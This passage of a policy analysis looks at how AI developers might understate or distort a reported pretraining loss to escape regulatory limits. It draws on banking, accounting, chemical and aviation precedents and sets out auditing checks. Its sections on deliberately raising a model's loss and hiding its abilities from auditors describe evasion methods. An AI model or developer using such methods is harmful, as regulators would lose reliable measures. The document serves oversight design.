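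| Penalty of 3 billion dollars | 9% |
| Penalty of 1 million dollars | No chance is high enough |

The last row is close to existing law. California's SB 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation. If a duty to report loss carried the same limit, a developer in this example would still be $279 million better off even if detection were certain. It would presumably also lose some trust and customers, and those losses belong in F too, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on them alone.

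Besides fining a developer that understated its loss, the regulator could make it serve the full delay. If that removed the whole gain, the chance needed would fall to 280 / 1,300, or about 22%. But the developer might already have earned part of the gain by then, so early detection matters.

K, the work of keeping false figures alongside the true ones, is greater for internal metrics because the developer relies on the true figures. A company that enters many versions in Chatbot Arena and publishes the best needs no second set of figures, because its engineers don't use that score to run the training cluster. It also faces no fine, so even a modest gain in publicity makes gaming worthwhile. Reporting a false loss takes more work because the true one appears in forecasts, run logs, comparisons of designs and budget requests, and someone has to keep the false version consistent with whatever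 the regulator may see. A regulator can add to this work by asking for several connected numbers. If it already has the ladder forecast, a false final loss will look odd unless the developer falsified the forecast months earlier.

Unlike the developer, however, a regulator doesn't know G. G is larger if rivals can keep training during the delay, so a rule that binds only one company needs stronger enforcement. Very large penalties also have a drawback, because loss is sensitive to details such as document length, and a regulator may hesitate to fine a company a billion dollars when an engineer might have used the wrong setting. If the developer expects such hesitation, p is lower than the rate at which inspectors find errors.

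### How a number drifts without a false statement

The calculation covers a developer that knowingly reports a false figure. A developer can also report accurate figures that become less and less informative, in which case there may be no offence to detect.

A developer can game an internal metric by changing the test. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the choice of tasks. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR is independent and gains nothing from either result, but a developer that chose its own tasks could easily choose ones that gave the result it preferred. Loss is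 harder to game this way because it averages over so many tokens that no single one matters much. A developer could still replace the whole test text with a harder one, and it might have a legitimate reason to do so, such as a leak of the original text.

A developer can also change which model is measured. Singh and colleagues point out that the version with a public score on Chatbot Arena was not guaranteed to be the version customers could use. The term "base model" is similarly ambiguous, because developers save many checkpoints during a run, often train several sizes, and sometimes resume training a base model after measuring it. A developer with two candidates could send the regulator an accurate loss for the weaker one and build its product from the other. A reporting duty therefore has to specify the model by how the developer uses it next, for example by requiring the loss of the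 exact checkpoint that enters post-training.

Developers can also shift their effort to a stage of training that a metric doesn't cover. Epoch AI describes how this happened with computation thresholds. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of the computation used in training, so a measure of pretraining captured nearly all of it. Developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning, on text written by other models, and on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. Regulators' measures often leave out these methods. The shift didn't require any intent to evade the law, because the methods were a good way to improve models.

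Ivanov estimated the size of this gap for loss. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same base-model loss, scores on the public capability index rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all downloadable reasoning models, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is not sure that leading private models behave the same way, but if they do, freezing pretraining loss would at most halve the pace of progress. A limit on loss would probably widen the gap by giving developers another reason to move effort into reinforcement learning.

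The hardest drift to notice is a change in which metric a developer uses to make its go and no-go decisions. Anyone who read developers' announcements could see that they had stopped reporting MMLU, but a developer can stop using a private metric without outsiders knowing. For example, it might start training its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing passages. Its researchers would then want a measure suited to the new objective, and the old loss might even get worse as the models improved. To check whether the developer still relies on the loss it reports, a regulator could ask for the documents managers used to approve the last large training run and see which metric they contain.

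### The dispute over loss

Critics of a limit on loss think it would be particularly easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan objects that a developer could make its loss look worse by adjusting training, without making the model any weaker.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero. Any auditor would notice this trick, but they expect subtler ones to exist.

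The example works because a badly predicted token can add any amount to the loss, while a perfect prediction adds zero. Developers can therefore make a good model's loss look bad much more easily than they can make a bad model's loss look good, at least on text they haven't seen. This is reassuring when developers use loss to show how capable their models are, but it becomes a concern once they want to keep their loss above a limit.

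Stein-Perlman shares Kaplan's view, while Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to distort than most alternatives. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra calling perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many schemes for slowing development, but Cotra is judging its usefulness and doesn't address gaming there.

Whether Davidmanheim's comparison holds depends on what loss is compared with. Larsen and colleagues agree that loss is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe, since loss is at least a definite number. When loss is compared with tests of the finished product, Kaplan has the better case, because anyone can buy access to the product and repeat the tests, while hardly anyone outside the company can use the base model.

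A developer that knows the test text can make its model's predictions worse only on that text. If the text is secret and covers many subjects, the developer would have to make predictions worse almost everywhere, which is harder to do without damaging the model. Ivanov's results were much the same whether the loss came from code, web pages or miscellaneous text, which suggests that a model that did badly only on the regulator's text would stand out. This protection fails if the developer can make predictions worse everywhere and later reverse the change.

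Larsen and colleagues would want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. They also think auditors may find it hard to settle whether it counts as gaming when a developer adopts an unusual tokenizer or a dataset that happens to raise the loss. They still support a limit on loss, because they think people would notice the worst abuses and could then amend the standard.

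None of these commentators supports the claim with an experiment, but a regulator could commission one without waiting for the leading developers. One team would train a small model and try to raise its loss on a secret text without hurting its performance after post-training. A second team would try to detect the manipulation. Until there are results, it seems safer to assume that Kaplan is right about a hard limit and Davidmanheim about milder uses, which give a developer little reason to game the metric.

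### Staff, whistleblowers and investors

A false loss is difficult to keep secret because many people need the true one. Engineers watched the loss continuously during the GPT-4.5 run, and researchers use it to choose the next design. Suppose ten people know that a reported figure is false, and each has a 2% chance of telling the regulator. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^10 = 0.18

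With twenty people it is 33%, which is above the 28% needed in the earlier example even before the regulator inspects anything. The company could let fewer people see the true loss, but then researchers would work without a number they rely on, and K would rise. Public benchmark scores offer less of this protection, because an employee who knows that the company published the best of 27 results may not think there is anything to report.

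The calculation assumes that people decide independently, and colleagues usually don't. They may share a manager and a belief in the company's mission, and own large amounts of stock that a billion-dollar fine would devalue. They also fear for their jobs. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who measures pretraining loss might not qualify. A law that required developers to report loss would need to extend the protections to the people who produce and use the figure.

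It would also help if pretraining engineers could recognise a false report. If the company's lawyers send the regulator a number that the engineers never see, the people who know the true number won't know that the report is false. The regulator could require the company to show each report to the team that made the measurement. This would take little effort, and anyone on the team could then testify if a report was false.

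Developers who mislead investors with gamed metrics also risk breaking securities law. In the United States, Rule 10b-5 under the Securities Exchange Act prohibits false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, including those of private companies. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that its loss figures are immaterial, since Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman as calling their publication "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". The US securities regulator also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. On a $1 billion penalty, a whistleblower would receive at least $100 million, which might be worth more than an engineer's shares.

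This law protects better against exaggeration than against understatement. Investors who buy shares because a company exaggerated its progress lose money when the truth comes out, and they have an obvious claim. If the company made its model look weak, those who bought shares may have got a bargain. Investors would have a complaint if they sold too cheaply, or if they bought without knowing that the company was exposed to a large fine. Both groups would also have to prove that the company knew the figure was false or was reckless about it.

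Investors also need a statement on which to base a claim. If a developer files its loss confidentially, investors never see the number, and their claim would have to rest on another statement from the company, such as an assurance that it complies with the law. Confidential filing may still be necessary to protect trade secrets, but it removes much of the deterrent that investors could provide.

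## What other industries learned from reporting internal numbers

Regulators in other industries have collected firms' private numbers for decades, and their experience shows what firms do once those numbers have consequences. The most useful evidence comes from banking, because supervisors let banks use their own estimates to determine their legal obligations, and researchers later compared those estimates with what happened. The effects of reporting rules in company accounts, chemicals and aviation have been measured less well, but each shows a different way to write a reporting duty.

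### The use test in banking

A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies, sets international minimum standards for it. Under the committee's first agreement, from 1988, a bank generally needed the same capital for a loan to a shaky company as for a loan to a sound one. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, allowed banks to use their own risk models instead. A bank estimates each borrower's probability of default, the chance that it will fail to repay within a year. A formula turns this estimate into a risk weight, which is higher for riskier borrowers:

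minimum capital = 8% · Σ (loan amount · risk weight)

A lower estimate of credit risk saves a bank money immediately. The Basel Committee responded with the use test, which lets a bank base its capital on an internal estimate only if it relies on that estimate in its own decisions. Paragraph 444 of Basel II requires the estimates to play "an essential role" in approving credit, managing risk, allocating capital and governing the bank, and it rules out estimates made only for the regulator. The committee's *The IRB Use Test* (2006) justifies the rule by arguing that a bank wants an estimate to be right if it uses it to make loans, but would gain from keeping a purely regulatory figure low. The same argument applies to AI developers.

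The test is fairly flexible in practice. A bank pricing a ten-year loan needs to know the risk over ten years, so it may use a different estimate from the one-year figure in the capital formula if it documents and can justify the difference. Supervisors gain confidence if both figures come from the same data, computer systems and quality checks. They worry if the regulatory figure rests on poorer data than the internal one, or if nobody at the bank would notice its quality declining. Supervisors could also give banks time to adapt. Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, planned to let banks extend their use of the ratings in phases (*The Use Test for Internal Ratings-Based Approaches under Basel II*, 2006).

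An AI developer would pass a similar test if it measured its reported loss with the same held-out text and software as the loss its managers read before approving a training run. It would fail if its compliance department calculated the reported loss on a separate text that no researcher looked at.

### How German banks rated their borrowers

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German banks after 2007. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the model-based approach, but those 45 made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements did not. The bank reported a probability of default for both.

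Suppose a company borrows from two of these banks, and the first bank's loan is already under the new approach while the second's is still waiting for approval. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default within a year, but a low estimate reduces the capital requirement only for the first. Behn and colleagues found that estimates under the new approach were 22% to 29% lower for the same company in the same year. At the median estimate of 0.38%, a difference of that size lowered the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

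The estimates were also too low in absolute terms. If supervisors had used actual default rates instead, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. Estimates for the loans still awaiting approval did not have the same downward bias. The underestimation was worst where banks benefited most from it, at banks short of capital and for borrowers whose estimates were already low. Under the formula, a small reduction in an already low estimate produces the largest cut in required capital.

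The banks had met the conditions meant to prevent this bias. They had to show that they had used each model internally for at least three years (the "use test"), supervisors examined the models before approving them, and the banks had to validate them every year. The use test may have limited the bias but didn't remove it, and nobody knows how large the bias would have been without the test.

Deliberate falsification doesn't explain the pattern well. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, the bank's estimate did not change significantly. The bias was larger in loans made after the reform. By 2010, estimates fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more for loans from the first year after the reform than for loans from the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and say that their paper is not about outright fraud. For example, a loan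 officer who hears that a company's best manager is leaving has less reason to enter that in the model once a worse rating raises the bank's capital requirement. Many small decisions of this kind could bias the estimates without anyone deciding to mislead the supervisor. A regulator that looked only for falsified loss figures at an AI developer could miss the same kind of bias.

The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans under the new approach, although they reported lower risk for them, which suggests that they knew these borrowers were riskier. An AI regulator could look for a similar mismatch between what a developer reports and how it spends its money. For example, the regulator should ask why a developer that reports a disappointing loss for a new base model then devotes a record amount of computing power to its post-training.

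The results were weaker for companies that also had a rating from an external agency, perhaps because the supervisor could have used that rating to notice when a bank's estimate was far too low. Only 0.1% of the companies in the sample had such a rating, so this is limited evidence, but it fits the other results.

### Trading losses and the timing of understatement

Loans can take years to default. Banks' trading desks give a quicker check, which Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, used to study large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. A bank reports its value-at-risk, or VaR, a level of loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Its capital requirement is proportional to that number:

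capital for trading risk = k · VaR

For this formula, the bank calculates VaR over ten days. Supervisors also compare the bank's daily VaR with its actual daily results, which is called backtesting. A day when the bank loses more than its VaR is an exception, and too many exceptions raise k. According to Begley and colleagues, k is 3.00 for a bank with up to four exceptions in the past year, 3.40 for one with five, and 4.00 for one with ten or more.

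This penalty is real and based on actual outcomes, but it works slowly and somewhat randomly. Over 250 trading days, a bank that reports its VaR accurately averages 2.5 exceptions and has about an 11% chance of five or more through bad luck. If a bank understates its VaR by 12% and its daily results follow a normal distribution, the average roughly doubles to five exceptions a year. That bank still has about a 44% chance of having four or fewer and avoiding the penalty.

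Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 expected of an accurate bank, but the rate changed greatly over time. It was 0.09 before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards.

Some of that rise came from markets being more volatile than expected. To separate this surprise from any incentive to under-report risk, the researchers looked at how much capital each bank had at the start of a quarter. A bank with less capital should have no more exceptions than its peers, because a bank that takes more risk can report a higher VaR. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, an increase about twice the average number of exceptions in the whole sample. The comparison allowed for lasting differences between banks and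 for market conditions that affected all of them. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most needed reliable figures.

The step in the penalty itself affected what banks reported. Banks that had just passed the limit of four exceptions had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks that had just stayed within it. Begley and colleagues explain this by the closer scrutiny and higher k that come with passing the limit. A bank within the limit tries hard to avoid them, while a bank that has passed it already faces much of the penalty and loses less by understating again. Bad models probably don't explain the difference, even though they would tend to produce exceptions in both quarters, because model quality is unlikely to change suddenly between four exceptions and five, and the link with low capital was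 also stronger just above the limit.

Backtesting still has consequences for banks. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that the Federal Reserve made JPMorgan hold billions of dollars more capital after its losses exceeded its reported risk in the turbulent markets of spring 2025. A regulator of AI developers would want a similar rule, under which repeated forecasting errors lead to closer supervision. The penalty should rise gradually with the size and number of errors, to avoid the effect that Begley and colleagues found.

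### Different ratings for the same borrower

Supervisors can also compare banks directly, because large loans often come from a group of banks, each of which gives the borrower its own rating. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) uses data from a US programme that collects these ratings. It compares 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013 with the median estimate for each loan.

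Some banks consistently estimated probabilities of default below the median, and those banks tended to have less capital. Estimates from low-capital and high-capital banks could differ by as much as one percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted amount of a typical loan by a third. The bias was larger for big loans, where it saves the most capital, and for borrowers that are not publicly traded, where outsiders can't easily prove an estimate wrong.

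On average, only 2.4 banks reported an estimate for each loan, so the median was often a crude benchmark. Poorly capitalised banks might also simply be more optimistic. To address this, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself and found that banks tended to report lower risk when their own capital was lower. They also found that low-capital banks' estimates were less closely related to the loans' interest rates.

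That last result limits how a regulator can respond. If a bank always reported four fifths of its true risk, the supervisor could multiply by 1.25, but the supervisor can't correct an estimate that has lost some of its information. Similarly, if an AI developer always reported a loss that was 0.02 too high, the reported trend would still be accurate. But if the developer added 0.02 only when it came close to a limit, the trend would be wrong just when the regulator had to act.

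### JPMorgan's new model

The bank studies describe averages, but the "London Whale" case of 2012 shows in detail how one risk figure failed. That detail is available because the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained the emails. Its report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), examines JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which managed $350 billion in surplus deposits. The office's London traders had built up a large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts.

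In January 2012, the position was losing money and the office was above its VaR limit. On 23 January, the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million in a two-word email. A week later, the bank approved a new VaR model for the office, which lowered its reported VaR for 27 January from $132 million to $66 million, although its holdings were the same.

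Someone had recommended lowering the office's limit from $95 million to $70 million along with the new model, but the bank left it unchanged, so the traders had room to buy more. Between the end of 2011 and the end of March 2012, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in net notional value, the amount on which the contracts' payments are based. In early April, the office's VaR was $68 million under the new model and would have been $192 million under the old one. The bank returned to the old model in May, and the position lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

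JPMorgan told the Subcommittee that it had not changed the model to let its traders take more risk. The Subcommittee's evidence suggests that the traders at least pressed for quick approval so that they could get back under the limit. The calculations also contained ordinary errors that lowered the result, and the man who designed the model spent hours each day entering data into spreadsheets by hand. He told investigators he was very surprised by the 50% drop.

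The case complicates the argument from reliance. JPMorgan used VaR every day to control its own risk, so the bank as a whole wanted it to be accurate. But the traders whose risk it limited wanted it to be low, and one of their colleagues had built the model. People within an AI company also have different interests. The researchers who choose the next design need an accurate measure of loss, but a team whose favourite project would be stopped at a certain loss may prefer another way of measuring it.

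JPMorgan normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months, but it didn't do so here. If it had, everyone would have seen that the new figure was half the old one on the same holdings. Recalculating the limit when it changed the model would also have helped. An AI developer that changes its tokenizer or test text needs to run the old and new measurements side by side and recalculate any limit based on them.

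A second metric could also have warned the bank. At the end of February, it put possible losses over a year of severe market stress at $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual loss. A risk manager called the figures "garbage". The bank's regulator had received copies of emails about the new VaR model but asked no questions at the time. Extra metrics and early notice help only if someone has the time and authority to follow them up.

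### The output floor

In 2017, the Basel Committee responded to this experience with an output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but the risk-weighted total that results can't fall below 72.5% of the total under the regulator's standard method:

risk-weighted total = max(total from the bank's models, 0.725 · total from the standard method)

Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are €100 billion under the standard method and €60 billion under its own models. Without the floor, it needs €4.8 billion of capital at 8%. With the floor, it needs €5.8 billion, and reducing its own figure further would not lower that requirement.

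The floor prevents extreme understatement of risk but still allows moderate understatement. For the German loans, the standard method gave an average risk weight of 61.6%, and Behn and colleagues calculated that the model-based formula would have given 59% for the same loans. If a bank's estimates lowered that by 17.5%, the result would be about 48.7%, which is still 79% of the standard figure, so a floor at 72.5% would not have corrected it. The floor also makes a bank whose loans really are very safe hold more capital than its risk requires.

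The output floor has also proved politically fragile. *US blows the floors off Basel III*, on the trade site Risk.net, describes how American regulators abandoned the output floors they had fought hard to include in the international agreement. The US plan of March 2026 leaves out the floor for banks' trading businesses, and Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on New Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reports immediate calls for European regulators to do something similar. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that the Federal Reserve's head of supervision expected a final vote on the plan by the end of 2026. A common limit for AI developers would face the same pressure as soon as one country relaxed it.

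A similar floor for AI would limit how much a developer's own figure could reduce its duties. If an outside measure indicated that a model needed full testing, a reassuring loss might shorten the tests but could not cancel them. Finding that measure would be harder for AI regulators than for bank supervisors, who already had a crude standard method that covered every loan. The obvious equivalent for AI is training computation, but by McCandlish's account it would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026.

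### Segment reporting in company accounts

Accounting rules make companies publish some of the numbers their managers use, but set no limits on them. Before 1998, a standard called SFAS 14 required large American companies to divide their results by industry. They could define an industry very broadly, so many, including IBM, reported a single segment. SFAS 131, which the US accounting standards board issued in 1997, replaced industries with the "management approach". A company now has to report the segments that its chief operating decision maker, usually the chief executive, reviews when allocating resources and judging performance. IBM went from one segment to seven. The international standard IFRS 8 has applied nearly the same rule since 2009.

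Companies report each segment's results using the measure their decision maker sees, even if it doesn't follow normal accounting rules. If the chief executive judges segments by profit before certain costs, the company publishes that figure and shows how the segments add up to the audited total. A segment generally needs its own entry once it accounts for 10% of revenue, profit or assets. The American accounting standards board considered exempting information that would help competitors but decided against it.

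When the rules changed, companies had to restate the previous year's results in the new form, so researchers could compare two versions of the same year for the same companies. Philip Berger and Rebecca Hann did this in *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring* (2003). The new versions showed more segments and more detail. Analysts and investors already knew some of this information, but its release still affected forecasts and share values. Companies also changed their behaviour afterwards in ways that suggested closer monitoring by shareholders.

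When Amazon first reported its cloud computing business separately, in April 2015, the figures showed an operating profit of $265 million on $1.57 billion of revenue in a single quarter. Investors had known about the business but not how profitable it was, and Amazon's shares rose about 14% the next day.

Companies have used their remaining discretion to hide some segments, although researchers disagree about why. Christine Botosan and Mary Stanford found in 2005 that companies had used the old rules to conceal profitable segments in industries with little competition, presumably to avoid attracting rivals. In 2007, Berger and Hann found clearer evidence that managers had concealed segments with poor profits, which might have led shareholders to ask questions, and mixed evidence that they had hidden segments from competitors. In 2011, Daniel Bens, Berger and Steven Monahan compared companies'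 published segments with confidential US Census data on individual factories, and found both motives among companies that reported several segments. Their method is worth copying because it checked public reports against data that the companies had given to another part of government for a different purpose.

The management approach is attractive for AI because a rule that covers whatever figures managers review before approving a large training run would automatically pick up a new metric if researchers quietly stopped relying on pretraining loss. A company could try to evade the rule by keeping an inconvenient figure out of the chief executive's papers. The chief executive would then have less information when approving a very expensive run, although someone could pass on the figure in a short conversation instead. American rules now also require companies to name the decision maker's position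 and report the main expenses that this person regularly sees for each segment, which makes such evasion a little harder.

Reporting internal numbers does little to make companies easier to compare. Two companies can divide similar businesses and measure profit differently while both follow the rules. AI developers' go or no-go metrics would differ at least as much.

### Internal findings about chemicals

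Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies to report evidence of chemical risks without specifying a metric. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The EPA normally allows 30 days. The company can't wait for conclusive proof, and it must report whether or not it was looking for the danger.

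Many companies seem to have reported too little. In 1991, the EPA offered to cap penalties at $1 million per company for firms that searched their files and handed over what they should have reported earlier. The companies submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports. Some may have been trivial, because the cap gave companies reason to include anything doubtful. Even so, with that many late submissions, the duty seems to have worked badly for fifteen years.

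The best-known offender was DuPont, which used PFOA, a very persistent chemical, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981, its supplier 3M told it that PFOA had been linked to eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont tested the blood of pregnant workers and learned that the chemical could pass from a mother to her baby. A few years later, it found PFOA in public drinking water near the plant. It reported neither finding to the EPA, although the law required it to. The EPA learned of both two decades after the blood tests, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had sued DuPont on behalf of a local farmer, sent it documents he had obtained in the case.

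In December 2005, DuPont agreed to pay a civil penalty of $10.25 million and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting it had broken the law. The EPA called it the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental statute. DuPont's net profit that year was about $2.1 billion, so the settlement cost roughly three days' profit. Private lawsuits cost far more. A panel of scientists that DuPont had agreed to fund found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017, DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours settled about 3,550 claims for $671 million.

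In the earlier calculation of when a company benefits from understating, DuPont faced a low chance of detection and a small public penalty. The private damages were larger, but they came more than thirty years after the first findings, so the managers who had kept quiet in the 1980s had little reason to give them much weight.

A duty like section 8(e) would suit AI in one respect, because nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. If a developer's staff discovered during a training run that a model could help with a cyberattack on a power grid, they would have to report it, whatever the model's loss. But such a duty can discourage testing, since a company doesn't have to report what it never learns. Internal go or no-go metrics are less likely to be avoided in this way, because a developer could skip an optional test of its model's biological knowledge but could hardly run a training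 cluster without measuring the loss.

The phrase "substantial risk" also leaves a lot to the company's judgement, and its lawyers will be tempted to read it narrowly. A duty to report specific numbers is clearer but misses unexpected dangers. A regulator could require companies to report a fixed set of metrics for every large training run, as well as any alarming finding.

### Flight data and limits on punishment

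Aviation regulators obtained a lot of internal data by giving up much of their power to punish. Airliners record speed, height, engine settings and many other values throughout a flight. Under the Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programme, an American airline collects these recordings from normal flights, not only after accidents. Software flags each flight on which a value passes a threshold, for example when the plane descends too fast close to the ground. The airline's analysts look for patterns, and the airline gives aggregate results to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

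Pilots initially feared that their employers and the government would use the recordings against them. In its 2001 rule, the FAA therefore promises not to use data from an approved programme in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines also remove crews' names from the data. Usually only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot from the union, can find out who was flying and ask them what happened.

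Airlines that operate nearly all US commercial flights now voluntarily contribute data to a shared system called ASIAS. Pooling the data helps because one airline that gets three ground-proximity warnings near the same hill can't easily tell whether its pilots or the approach route is at fault. If ten airlines get warnings there, the route is the more likely cause.

It is hard to measure how many lives FOQA has saved. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of the FAA and the industry, reported that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Airlines also installed better warning equipment, improved training and replaced old aircraft in those years, so FOQA accounts for only part of the decline.

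Collecting data also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined records of earlier traffic around the airport and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. The FAA had this information, which came from traffic records rather than airlines' flight recorders, but had not recognised the danger.

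This precedent is most useful to an AI regulator that wants to use internal metrics as background evidence. A developer would have less reason to distort its loss figures if the law let the regulator use them to ask questions and publish industry-wide trends, but not to stop a training run. Developers might accept this arrangement because they would learn how their pace compared with their rivals'. The protection would also have to cover later laws, or the prospect of a future limit would still give developers a reason to distort their figures. It should exclude deliberately false reports, just as the FAA's promise excludes deliberate acts.

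### The four arrangements compared

| Precedent | Who sets the metric | Who checks it | What happens when a limit binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | The bank builds the model; supervisors define what it must estimate | Supervisors approve models and compare estimates with later losses | The bank must hold more capital or take less risk; banks short of capital reported lower risk |
| Segment reporting | The company, through the figures its chief decision maker reviews | Auditors and the securities regulator | There is no limit, but disclosure can help rivals or embarrass managers; some companies merged segments |
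| Chemical findings | Nobody in advance; the law covers any finding of substantial risk | Mostly the company itself, until documents come out | The company must report and may face restrictions and lawsuits; DuPont did not report |
| Flight data | The airline chooses thresholds in a programme that the FAA approves | The airline's analysts and the FAA; pooled data allow comparison | The airline reviews the flight and may change training; the FAA does not punish except for criminal or deliberate acts |

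Firms seem to distort their numbers more when an honest report would hurt them more. The bank studies support this best because they compare the same bank or borrower under different incentives. Comparisons between industries are much weaker evidence. Airlines may share data readily because of the FAA's promise, but they also lose customers when any airline's aircraft crashes, while a chemical company faced no such immediate loss from PFOA.

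Problems arose mainly when no independent party could promptly check the firm's figure against other evidence. The firm chooses or builds the metric in three of the four cases, but that was not the main source of trouble. Bank supervisors could check against later defaults, other banks' ratings and daily trading results. The EPA had almost no such evidence until a lawsuit produced DuPont's files.

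### Where the analogy to AI fails

Supervisors can check a bank model's predictions against what later happens. If a bank gives a thousand companies a 1% chance of default within a year and thirty of them default, the supervisor knows that something is wrong. Regulators have no comparable way to check an inference from an AI model's loss to how dangerous the model is. They can't wait for a thousand models to be released and then count how many caused a disaster.

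An AI regulator can, however, check a reported number more directly than a bank supervisor can. Pretraining loss is measured on a model that already exists, so if the developer has kept the model and the test text, someone else can recalculate the loss and should get practically the same number. Two honest banks can disagree for years about a probability of default, because it is a judgement about the future. But the AI regulator is much less able than the bank supervisor to check what the reported number means.

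The closest equivalent to backtesting is to compare a developer's forecasts with the losses its finished models reach, but there are few models to compare. A developer that wanted to put off an inspection would forecast losses that were too high. An honest developer's forecasts should also be too high about half the time, so the chance of this happening five times in a row is 1 in 32. At three large base models a year, collecting even that modest evidence would take almost two years. A bank's trading desk provides about 250 results a year, and Begley and colleagues still needed data from many banks to find the pattern.

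Unlike banks, which rate some of the same borrowers, AI developers also don't rate one another's models. A regulator could create some overlap by giving every developer the same downloadable model and the same text, and asking each to measure the loss with its usual software. Plosser and Santos mention that the British regulator did something similar in 2012, when it compared banks' risk figures for a hypothetical common portfolio. Differences between developers' answers would show how much their procedures affect the measured loss. The exercise could not show whether a developer treated its own secret model the same way.

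Mistakes in banking are often reversible. A supervisor that finds an estimate too low can make the bank raise more capital, usually before the bank fails. But once an AI developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, a regulator that discovers the reported loss was wrong can't recall them. Checks that come years later, as most do in banking, would be too late for such a model.

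## Auditing a reported number

An auditor who doubts a developer's reported loss can measure it again with little compute. But a second measurement proves little if the developer bases its decisions on a different number, hands over the wrong model, or has trained a better model without declaring it. A careful auditor would address the first two possibilities before repeating the measurement.

### Finding the right number and the right model

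The auditor begins with the records of past decisions. The auditor should take the list of large training jobs from the cluster's logs, pick several at random, and ask for the documents that managers read before approving them. A developer that chose which decisions to show could prepare favorable records in advance. If the documents contain a different metric from the reported one, the report fails the use test that bank supervisors apply.

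Checking approval documents for the reported metric catches figures that only the compliance department uses and metrics that researchers have quietly abandoned. It misses decisions that managers made in conversation. Once developers know that auditors read these documents, they may also add the metric to every one out of habit, whether or not anyone looks at it.

Next, the auditor must confirm that the model on the test machine is the one the company trained. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single parameter changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. The developer computes a hash for every checkpoint during training and sends it to the auditor the same day. The auditor learns nothing about the parameters from the hash. Months later, the auditor computes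 the hash of the file the developer presents and checks whether it matches one received during training.

A match shows that the file has not changed since that day, but it doesn't show how the developer made it. A company could submit hashes from a weaker decoy model and train its real one elsewhere. To check the history, the auditor can pick a stretch of training, start from the checkpoint at its beginning, feed in the recorded data, and see whether the result agrees with the next checkpoint. Suppose, as an illustration, that a run has 1,000 such stretches and the developer falsified 5% of them to hide some of its training data. If the auditor repeats 20 stretches at random, the chance of hitting at least one false one is

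1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 = 0.64

With 60 stretches it is 95%, but repeating them takes 6% of the original run's computation, which is a lot to ask for a very large model. The auditor can use the same method to check that the product was trained from the base model, by repeating the first steps of post-training from the checkpoint whose loss the developer reported.

### Measuring the loss again

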